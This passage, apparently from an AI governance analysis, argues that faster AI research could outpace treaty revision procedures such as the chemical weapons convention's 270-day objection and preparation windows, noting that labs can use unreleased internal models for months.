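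Not every step would speed up equally, since large pretraining runs and new data centres still take months. If the next method needed new hardware or a new pretrained model, it would spread more slowly than the division suggests. These steps would hardly delay a method that ran on existing chips and models, as RL largely did.

The first public sign of a new method may also come later. Anthropic's loss curve, as 机器之心 describes it, ends with three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released, the last of them well ahead of its best public model on the capability index. A company that uses such models for its own research can benefit from a new method for months before the revision process starts.

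AI could help governments too, by drafting texts or checking developers' reports. That would shorten the time needed to notice a change and propose a revision, which took seven months in the typical case. It would not shorten the chemical weapons procedure's 90 days for governments to object and 180 days for them to prepare. Those 270 days alone are longer than RL would have taken to reach parity at twice the speed.
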